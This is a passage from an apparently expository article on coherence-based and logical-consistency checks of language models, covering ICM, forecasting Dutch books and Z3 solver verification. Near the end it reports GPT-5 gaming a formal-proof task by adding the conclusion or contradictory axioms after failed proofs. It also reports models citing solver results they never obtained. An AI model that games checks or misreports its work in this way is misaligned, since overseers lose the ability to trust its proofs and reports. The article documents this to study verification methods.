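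T starts high and falls during the search. When T is 1, the program accepts a one-point drop in the score 37% of the time, but when T is 0.1, it does so less than once in 20,000 tries. Accepting some drops early helps it escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve.

The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake. They repeated the experiments with the correct labels removed from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on the correct labels on the math problems and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On a third task, judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, training on ICM's labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. ICM was also 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had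 written, compared with 60% for people.

The researchers then used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

TruthfulQA is a demanding test for ICM because a model could have found a coherent pattern in popular misconceptions rather than in the truth. ICM's success suggests that these models had learned to tell many misconceptions from facts. With Llama 70B, ICM matched training on correct labels, but with Llama 8B it fell moderately short.

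The formula for U(D) has no term for truth. If someone reversed every label in a perfect set for the pairs of replies, the new labels would follow an equally clear pattern and still obey the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other. ICM can score the original labels higher only because the model has learned from its training text what "more helpful" usually means.

Wen and colleagues designed a task in which that knowledge would be useless. They generated pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and always counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. This was a fair test of the method's limits, but a person with the same instructions would have failed too, since nothing in the poems or the instructions reveals the preference. It is more worrying when a question is clear and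 has a true answer, but another pattern fits the examples better.

### When another pattern wins

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why this can happen. They examine methods that search a model's internal activity for a marker of truth, using checks built on logical relations. They argue that coherence is too weak to identify such a marker because other properties also satisfy it. These include being true in some imaginary world, which is the alternative systems objection again, and being believed by most Westerners.

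Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, created such competition on purpose. In one test, a model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer from one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods follow whichever pattern is most noticeable to the model.

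They also used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that whether a statement was true was unrelated to whether it was left-wing or right-wing. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' politics better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes found by analyzing the main differences in the model's internal activity. In a similar test with comments from a news site, most methods meant to identify sexually explicit comments were at least as good at identifying toxic ones.

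These labels can be free of contradiction, because "left-wing" and "right-wing" divide the statements as neatly as "true" and "false" do. A person who saw only the labels' coherence score would have no reason to suspect that the labels marked political leaning instead of truth.

These results may not apply directly to ICM. Because ICM was expensive to run, Canavan and colleagues used a cheaper method in which a model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide for the next round, and repeats the process. Earlier work had found that the two methods produced similarly accurate labels. The cheaper method failed on the political statements, but it was the only one that followed the instructions on the news comments. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B without a chain of thought. The model may have lacked the information to classify many of the political statements as true or false, while the wording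 would often have made their politics obvious.

A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had trouble with questions that have no correct answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with opinions, such as whether gun ownership is a basic part of personal liberty. A good method would give confident scores to the math solutions and noncommittal scores to the opinions. Some methods did well on the math, but all of them scored the opinions about as confidently as the math.

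Even a few correct labels helped with the same model. The task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. No method trained on those examples scored above 0.75, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained only on labeled statements about which of two numbers was larger scored 0.87. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, so this remedy isn't reliable either.

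### Does pretraining rule out coherent falsehoods?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, adding one answer at a time:

coherence = Σ log<sub>2</sub> P(answer n, given answers 1 to n − 1)

ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones.

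In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, have 17.5% each. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular than mayonnaise on the same food (35% against 30%). Choosing the most popular sauce for each food separately gives a combination with only a 17.5% probability, while the most coherent choice, mayonnaise on both, has 30%.

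Olsson considered joint probability as a measure of coherence and rejected it, because it can give two witnesses who agree completely the same score as two who only partly agree. If coherence is defined as joint probability, more coherent answers are more probable by definition. But the probability is the model's own estimate, so whether more coherent answers are more likely to be true depends on how well that estimate matches the world.

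Qiu and colleagues address the worry that their method would favor a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has already given the model a great deal of information, so most coherent falsehoods conflict with that information and get low scores. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

This is close to Lewis's position, with pretraining as the source of initial credibility. It accounts well for ICM's success on mathematics and TruthfulQA, and for its failure on the poems. It also fits one of Qiu and colleagues' own experiments, in which GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard math problems and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them directly. The researchers then compared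 the joint probability of several solutions on related topics with the product of their separate probabilities, which amounts to taking the logarithm of Shogenji's measure. The honest solutions scored higher on this test. However, the deception was artificial, and the researchers don't know whether the test would work on deception that arises naturally.

The reply is less convincing for the political statements. Nothing in the training text conflicts with sorting statements into left and right, so pretraining does not rule out those labels. Pretraining may even favor them, because political language is easy to recognize. Ruling out patterns that conflict with the text is only part of the method's task. It must also distinguish truth from the other patterns that the text supports.

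Self-consistent errors create a different problem, because the model gives the false answer a high probability. Comparing its answers to different questions might still expose the error. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital may still correctly place the country's parliament in Canberra. Tan and colleagues only repeated the same question, so they didn't test this. But if the model's other answers fit the mistake or are unrelated to it, maximizing coherence will preserve the mistake.

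The theory's mathematical guarantee also depends on what the model has learned. It applies to a procedure that balances coherence against accuracy on N examples with correct labels. If the model would need B bits to encode the correct answers to all the questions (B is their coherence with the minus sign removed), then with probability 1 − δ the procedure's accuracy is at least

1 − √((4B + 2.9 + 2 log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ))/N)

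Suppose B is 100 and δ is 0.05. The formula then guarantees only 36% accuracy with 1,000 labeled examples, and 80% with 10,000. If the model assigns the truth a lower probability, so that B is 500, then 1,000 examples guarantee nothing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee doesn't show that their method beats others in practice. They offer only a conjecture about when maximizing coherence without checking it against correct labels would produce the same result.

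In early trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers found that repeated rounds of making its answers to math problems more coherent were unstable. They suspect that the process sometimes settled on answers that were highly coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behavior. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% in the best setup, and from about 30% to 40% on separate problems.

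Each run's best round averaged higher, at 46%, and typically came about halfway through. Part of this difference is luck, because picking the best of 40 results favors high ones. Still, Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, which a developer can detect only by comparing the answers with correct ones.

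## Checking answers to logically related questions

Asking a model related questions can expose mistakes that it repeats every time. If it says in one conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia and in another that Canberra is, at least one answer must be wrong, because Australia has only one capital. Checks of this kind follow five steps:

1. Choose a claim, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."
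2. Write other questions whose answers depend logically on that claim.
3. Ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.
4. Test whether the answers have the required relation.
5. If they don't, flag them for a person or change one of them.

Nobody has to know the right answers, so the method also works for questions about the future. The table lists the most common relations. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false.

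| Relation | What must hold | Version for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Exactly one of A and ¬A is true | P(A) + P(¬A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A ↔ A′, where A′ is a rewording of A | P(A) = P(A′) |
| Contrapositive | (A → B) ↔ (¬B → ¬A) | P(A → B) = P(¬B → ¬A) |
| Transitivity | If A → B and B → C, then A → C | P(A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(C) if both rules are certain |
| Exclusivity | ¬(A ∧ B) | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 |

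The contrapositive of "If the parcel left on Monday, it arrived by Friday" is "If the parcel did not arrive by Friday, it did not leave on Monday." Some tests allow the answer "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". For these tests, *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule in which negating a statement swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged.

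Transitivity also applies to order in time. Lin and colleagues had models compare the dates of every pair of items in sets of 20, and drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, is a contradiction. A program then puts the items in a good overall order, and the inconsistency score is the share of arrows that point backwards in that order. GPT-4o scored 1% on a set of recent items and 14% on a set of ancient ones.

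Checking answers two at a time can't establish that a whole set is consistent, as the parcel premises showed. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) proves this, and also proves that the number of checks needed grows exponentially in the worst case. For example, ten answers form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

### What a set-level score counts

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, a benchmark of 1,904 questions in 493 logically related sets. The researchers tested eighteen models. The best, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly but reached 46.7% set-level consistency. The gap between the two figures ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points across the models.

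The paper's abstract doesn't define set-level consistency, and researchers use the idea in two ways. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) counts a set as consistent only if every answer is right. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) counts a set as consistent if the answers and the premises can all be true together, and scores accuracy separately.

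If ConsistencyBench counts a set as correct only when every answer is right, a model with 83% accuracy and unrelated errors would get about 49% of the sets right (0.83<sup>3.86</sup>, since the sets average 3.86 questions). That is close to GPT-4.1's score, so most of the gap between accuracy on single questions and accuracy on sets would come from giving the model about four chances to make a mistake instead of one, and wouldn't show that related questions are especially hard.

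The score would still be informative. If the model answered each set from one settled belief, its errors would cluster, because a false belief would make several answers wrong. At 83% accuracy, about 83% of the sets would be completely right if the errors were packed into as few sets as possible, and about 34% if they were spread out, one to a set. A result near 49% suggests that the model answered the questions within a set mostly independently.

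If consistency only requires that the answers can all be true together, a model with unrelated errors would be consistent on at least 49% of sets, since some sets with wrong answers would also pass. GPT-4.1 would then be about two points below that level, which is within the sampling error for 493 sets. Johnson and Marasović, in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose comparing a model's consistency with what equally accurate models could achieve, which would avoid much of this confusion.

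Under Salla and colleagues' definition, a model that always answered "unknown" would never contradict itself, because "unknown" commits it to neither side. Salla and colleagues therefore also report accuracy and how often models answer "unknown".

The repair method in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, Consistency-Guided Decoding, requires no extra training. It uses natural language inference, in which a program judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, to find and repair conflicting answers. Across 17 models, it raised set-level consistency by 6.6 points on average, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy on single questions rose by 2.8 points on average.

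The gain in accuracy matters more than the gain in consistency, because a repair can make answers consistent by removing a true one, as in the parcel example. The gain in accuracy may also explain most of the gain in consistency. If a model is 83% accurate and its errors are unrelated, 2.8 more points of accuracy would raise the share of completely correct sets from 49% to 55%.

Any repair method must decide which answer to change. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes an earlier system, BeliefBank, that used a solver to flip the answers that conflicted most with the others. This helps if most of the answers are right. But if a model has given four answers that fit Sydney being Australia's capital and one that fits Canberra, the solver would flip the correct one.

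### Rewording one question

Gu and Chen built 350 families of five questions. In one family, a question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, states that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Other versions in the same family replace the rule with its contrapositive, ask whether the ground is not wet, or ask "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The permitted answers are "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined".

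GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If it had made unrelated errors at the same rate on every version, that figure would have been 95%, so the rewording must have made the questions harder. The model correctly answered 98.7% of the passive-voice versions but only 72.4% of the contrapositives. The reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right in 96.9% of the families.

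Turning on explicit reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's family score to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without explicit reasoning, because large gains and losses cancelled out.

| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Invalid "if" arguments | 84% | 98% |
| Basic "if", "and" and "or" arguments | 86% | 100% |
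| "All" and "some" | 92% | 20% |

Scores for the other three kinds didn't change. On the 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it. That answer was always wrong, so with reasoning the model was too cautious about valid inferences. Developers could encourage the same mistake if they reward abstention without also testing the model on answerable questions.

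*Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* also reports mixed effects. In four models, prompting for a chain of thought reduced contradictions in deductive reasoning but increased them in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for a set of facts.

Some of the failures in Gu and Chen's test may come from awkward English. Gu and Chen didn't test people, but many people would hesitate over whether to answer "yes" or "no" to a question with two negations. A model that misreads such a question might not have contradictory beliefs about the ground.

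Newer models also have trouble with a single "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among questions the models had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated version 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. The open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. The researchers examined the internals of four of those models and found that negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favored alternative, such as Paris, but the model still gave the original answer when support for it was strong enough.

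### Using a model as the checker

A language model can also check the answers, but it must then identify which combinations of answers are consistent. *LogiConBench* tests this ability. A program builds a network of statements linked by logical rules, picks two to five of the statements, computes which combinations of "true" and "false" are consistent, and translates the statements into English.

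In the easier task, the model receives one combination and decides whether it leads to a contradiction. In a harder one, it must list every consistent combination. Take the statements "the parcel left on Monday", "if the parcel left on Monday, it arrived by Friday" and "the parcel arrived by Friday", and read the rule as "it did not leave on Monday or it arrived by Friday". Of the eight combinations, four are consistent:

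| Left on Monday | Rule | Arrived by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | True | False |

The strongest of the 14 models mostly scored between 85% and 95% on the easier task. On the harder task, the best model, GPT-5, produced a perfect list only 34% of the time on average, even with worked examples. Its score fell to 15.5% with five statements. The scoring explains part of the difference between the tasks, since guessing gets 50% on the easier one and almost nothing on the harder one. GPT-5 often came close to a perfect list, with partial-credit scores of 0.71 to 0.83 out of 1.

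The easier task is more relevant to checking a model's answers. These are the results with five statements and no worked examples:

| Model | Consistent combinations judged correctly | Contradictory combinations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% | 2.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 found nearly every contradiction but would make a poor checker, because it also judged about two thirds of the consistent combinations to be contradictory. Claude 3.5 Haiku would accept almost every combination as consistent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but anyone who uses a model as a checker should measure both kinds of error.

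### Scoring the probabilities of words

Richardson and colleagues check the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words instead of its written answers. In their negation test, described earlier, a word should be a plausible ending for exactly one of two sentences. The researchers first rescale each word's probability, since even a good ending may have a low probability when many others compete with it. If the rescaled probabilities are p and q, the probability that exactly one ending is plausible is

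S = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, S is 0.62. A model with no information, which gives both endings 0.5, would get S<sub>0</sub> = 0.5. The final score measures the improvement over that baseline:

(S − S<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − S<sub>0</sub>)

In this example it is 0.24. A score of 1 would mean that the model satisfied the relation perfectly.

Implications have a different baseline. If a model accepts "dog" as an ending for "A golden retriever is a", it should also accept "mammal". The relation fails only if the model accepts "dog" and rejects "mammal", so S is 1 − p(1 − q) and the baseline is 0.75. Larger models did worse on this test. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, beat the baseline on 80% of the examples, but the 12-billion-parameter version beat it on only 45%.

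The larger model may still have learned just as much about dogs. A model that gives both words a probability of 0.1 gets S = 0.91 and passes because its probability for "dog" is so low. If a model instead gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6, it gets S = 0.64 and fails, though this may only be because "dog" is the more natural word. Richardson and colleagues found that larger models tended to give the specific word a higher probability than the general one, and they warn against concluding that these models are worse at reasoning.

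### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 0.6 probability of happening and a 0.5 probability of not happening. By these estimates, $0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A happens, and $0.50 is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets at these prices collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out $1, so the seller makes a sure profit of $0.10. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, buying both tickets from the forecaster would guarantee a profit instead.

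Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a Dutch book exactly when the forecasts don't fit any probability distribution.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to test forecasts from eight models, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview. They took questions from two forecasting sites and from news articles, generated related questions, and asked for each forecast separately. Their measure of profit assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. For P(A) = p and P(not A) = q, it is

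−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation score about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. At the 0.01 threshold, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

The researchers then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that forecasting error rose in exact proportion to inconsistency, and 0 would mean no such relation.

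| Relation tested | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast for a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. But error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also correlated with forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38. Part of the pattern therefore arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate at forecasting. The comparison also involved only 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and several used the same model with different prompts.

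A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the one for "A and B", since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be why that check was a better guide to accuracy.

Making the forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A simple repair would change 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A to 0.55 and 0.45. This slightly lowers the sum of the two squared errors whether or not A happens, from 0.41 to 0.405 if it does and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. But if A happens, the forecast for A alone gets worse, with its squared error rising from 0.16 to 0.2025. When Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with a related method, the forecasts became more consistent on the relations used for the repair, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other relations or more accurate.

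A later study found a closer link between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 related questions about a stock's return on the next trading day. They calculated the largest sure profit per dollar of total bets:

maximum over bets b of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ b<sub>i</sub>(M<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)

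Here p<sub>i</sub> is the forecast for event i, and M<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if that event happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A negative b<sub>i</sub> is a bet against event i, and the sizes of the bets can add up to at most 1. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, the best plan is to bet $0.50 against each event, which guarantees a profit of $0.05.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by profit closely matched their ranking by Brier score (rank correlation 0.91), though the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some models had training data from after the dates in question, which might have included some of the outcomes and made those models look both more accurate and more consistent.

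Small changes in the prompt also affected consistency. For example, gpt-oss-120b became less consistent when the user added "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated its inconsistencies. Repeating each question separately would not have revealed the inconsistencies, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts.

Models do better on some simpler relations. For instance, Bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Most models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored very well on checks like this.

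### What failing and passing establish

A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, provided the questions are related in the way the check assumes. "Will Smith win?" and "Will Jones win?" are not opposites if a third candidate is running, so "no" could be the right answer to both. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject badly formed questions for this reason.

Even a valid check doesn't show which answer is wrong. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, the better forecast for A might be 0.6, 0.5 or something else.

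A model can pass a consistency check even if all its answers are wrong. If a model put a list of historical events in exactly the reverse order, Lin and colleagues' test would find no loops, though every comparison would be false. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A model that answers "yes" to Sydney and "no" to Canberra passes the check on Australia's capital, though both answers are wrong.

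## Solver checks and training to stop at a contradiction

Checking a model's answers against one another can miss a contradiction already in the question. Two other methods check the premises first. One translates them into logic and passes them to a solver. The other trains the model to check them itself and stop if they conflict.

### Testing the premises before the claim

The parcel premises are short enough to write out in full for Z3. In SMT-LIB, the language that Z3 and similar solvers read, they look like this:

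```
(declare-const A Bool)  ; the parcel left on Monday
(declare-const B Bool)  ; it arrived by Friday
(declare-const C Bool)  ; the sender lives in Lyon
(declare-const D Bool)  ; the sender owns a horse
(assert A)
(assert (=> A B))
(assert (not B))
(assert C)
(check-sat)
```

The first four lines introduce statements that may be true or false, and "=>" means "if ... then". The last line makes Z3 check whether all the assertions can be true together. Z3 prints "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, because none of the 16 combinations of truth values makes all four premises true. Without "not B", it would print "sat".

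A claim follows from consistent premises if adding its denial gives unsat. On its own, though, that test would approve the sender's horse, as ParaSuite's solver reward would, because the parcel premises already give unsat without the denial. Three tests are enough to avoid this flaw:

| Premises alone | Premises and claim | Premises and denial | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat | Sat | Unsat | The claim follows |
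| Sat | Unsat | Sat | The denial follows |
| Sat | Sat | Sat | The premises leave the claim open |
| Unsat | Unsat | Unsat | The premises are inconsistent |

If a solver returns unsat for the premises with the claim and also for the premises with its denial, the premises are inconsistent. If they could all be true together, the claim would be either true or false in that case, so at least one test would return sat. A program can detect the inconsistency from these two tests, but testing the premises alone first takes only one call.

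To find which premises conflict after a solver returns "unsat", a program can look for a minimal conflicting set, a group of premises that can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. A simple method is to remove each premise in turn and test the rest. Without A, the remaining parcel premises are consistent, so A is part of the conflict. The same is true of the delivery rule and "not B". Without C, the rest still conflict, so the program discards C and reports the other three, which de Kleer's system would record as a nogood. The set narrows the search for a false premise but doesn't identify one. If there are several separate conflicts, the program has to repeat the search after each repair.

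Z3 also handles arithmetic. In the library problem, the minimal conflicting set contains the total of 50 books as well as the two German percentages, because a library with no books would satisfy both percentages.

### A model that works with a solver

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained three open-weight Qwen models to write programs like the one above. A model has up to ten turns per problem. On each turn it can send Z3 a program and read the result, or give its final answer.

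The training examples came from another model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which attempted about 3,000 reasoning problems, usually three times each. The researchers kept 10,785 of its 14,307 attempts. Each had a correct answer and at least one substantial program that got a verdict from Z3. That program also had to contain at least a quarter of the problem's words, not counting common ones. This word requirement excludes programs unrelated to the problem, but a program with the right words and a reversed rule would pass it.

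The Qwen models first learned to imitate the good attempts. They then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of attempts at the same problem and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The worse attempt had either failed or reached the right answer with a weak program.

The researchers tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each.

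| Model size | Average accuracy, before → after | Right on all four attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% |

Training mainly improved reliability. Before training, the smallest model already solved 97% of the problems at least once in four attempts. Afterwards, it solved as many in a single attempt. The share of its solver calls that ended in an error fell from 41% to 19%, and the share that returned unsat rose from 12% to 35%, which suggests that it was proving more claims by ruling out their denials. On five hard benchmarks, a version trained on full solver sessions got all four attempts right on 40.9% of problems, compared with 12.6% for a version trained only on final answers.

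None of these scores measures how well the models detect inconsistent premises, but Ganguly and colleagues give two transcripts that bear on it. The first problem gives twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people and asks whether one of them is huge. The trained 4-billion-parameter model tested the claim and its denial, and Z3 returned unsat for both. It then tested the premises alone, got unsat again, and answered that the premises contradict themselves. The untrained model kept rewriting an 80-line program with the same errors. The trained model's explanation cites the three results but doesn't name the conflicting premises, so a user would still have to search through all 24. A minimal conflicting set would have helped. The researchers mention that Z3 can supply such information, but it wasn't their main training signal.

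In the second transcript, the trained model caused a contradiction by adding an assumption. The premises allow an animal called Rockie to be a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out a rabbit that is also a turtle. The model first got sat for both the claim and its denial, which was enough to answer "uncertain". It then assumed that these kinds of animal don't overlap, and both tests came back unsat. It tested the premises with this assumption included, found them inconsistent, withdrew the assumption and answered "uncertain". The untrained model made similar assumptions and answered "false", as many people would.

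### Errors in the translation

Z3 couldn't detect that the contradiction about Rockie came from the model's additions, because it checks only the program it receives. A wrong translation can also hide a real contradiction. If a model reverses the delivery rule and writes "if B then A", the parcel premises become consistent, since A can be true and B false. They also become consistent if the model uses one symbol for "arrived by Friday" in the rule and a different one in the third premise. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as unrelated symbols.

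Other mistakes create contradictions. Suppose a parcel was in Lyon on Monday and in Paris on Thursday. If a translation leaves out the days and adds that a parcel can be in only one place, it is unsatisfiable. All of these translations run without an error message, so *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports separately whether a translation runs and whether it gives the right answer.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often three small models from 2024 translated single sentences correctly. On three benchmarks with short, simple sentences, 66.1% to 73.6% of the translations matched the reference. If each translation has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance of translating all the premises of a four-premise problem correctly is 24%. On longer sentences, 23% of the translations were right, 43% were malformed, and 34% were well formed but wrong.

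Stronger models write formal code that nearly always runs, which can make their mistakes harder to notice. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When the models translated and proved in one go, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. In another setup, a model first wrote a translation and then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a proof attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 runs the researchers examined, it had added the conclusion itself as an axiom, and in 12 it had made the axioms contradictory, so anything could be proved.

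Comparing the two steps reveals an added axiom but not a mistake in the original translation. In one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences the same way, so the proof was trivial, and Lean accepted it even though neither the translation nor the proof included the fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo.

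Kim and colleagues also had the models try to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If both proofs succeed, either the translations differ or the premises are inconsistent. A language model reviewed the cases this test flagged and judged that seven of 203 problems from FOLIO, a widely used logic benchmark, had contradictory premises. Apparently, even problems that researchers wrote with logic in mind can contain contradictions.

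Legal text is harder. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used 610 examples from real non-disclosure agreements. For each example, a model translated a clause and a claim into logic, and the solver Z3 determined whether the clause implied the claim, contradicted it or left it open. The results were right 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42% to 60% with four other models. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%.

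Some of the errors were debatable. In one example, a clause covers all information disclosed in any form, and the claim is that confidential information may include things people say aloud. A lawyer would probably agree, but the researchers counted the question as open because the clause doesn't mention speech. Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of the examples, so part of the difficulty is deciding which unstated assumptions a translation may include.

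Claude's accuracy was higher, at 83.0%, when the researchers asked it to run the solver and report the result itself. But all five models sometimes reported a result without running the solver, so a mention of Z3 in a reply doesn't show that Z3 was used.

### Checking the translation

A language model asked to check whether a translation is right can miss many errors. Clark and Katz tested this with long sentences, using correct translations and copies with one deliberate error, such as a missing "not". The best model accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but also about half of the wrong ones.

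Their own program, FOL-Proof, uses a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand to derive the possible meanings of a sentence, then has Z3 check whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of them. It classified all 2,000 long examples correctly. When Clark and Katz required every sentence in a problem to pass, every answer was right, but the program answered only 25.5% of the questions from ProofWriter, one of the simpler benchmarks. When they instead accepted the first translation that ran, it answered 76.5% of the questions correctly, but about 15% of its answers were wrong. The strict check therefore removed the wrong answers but also two thirds of the right ones. They also adapted the program to each benchmark's conventions, so it may answer even fewer questions elsewhere.

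In five cases, FOL-Proof accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P". The grammar permits this reading, but people rarely intend it. If one report says that some parcels did not arrive and another says that one did, this translation would make the reports contradict each other, though no reader would see a contradiction between them.

Other systems look for disagreement between translations. *SymDiag* (2026) translates the same reasoning two ways and flags steps where the results differ. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it. These checks can catch unstable translations, but if a model makes the same mistake every time, its translations will still agree. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that no automatic check can certify in general that a translation preserves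 the original meaning.

### Training a model to stop

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) trains a model to check the premises in ordinary text. It relies on a symbolic program only during training, so using the model requires no translation.

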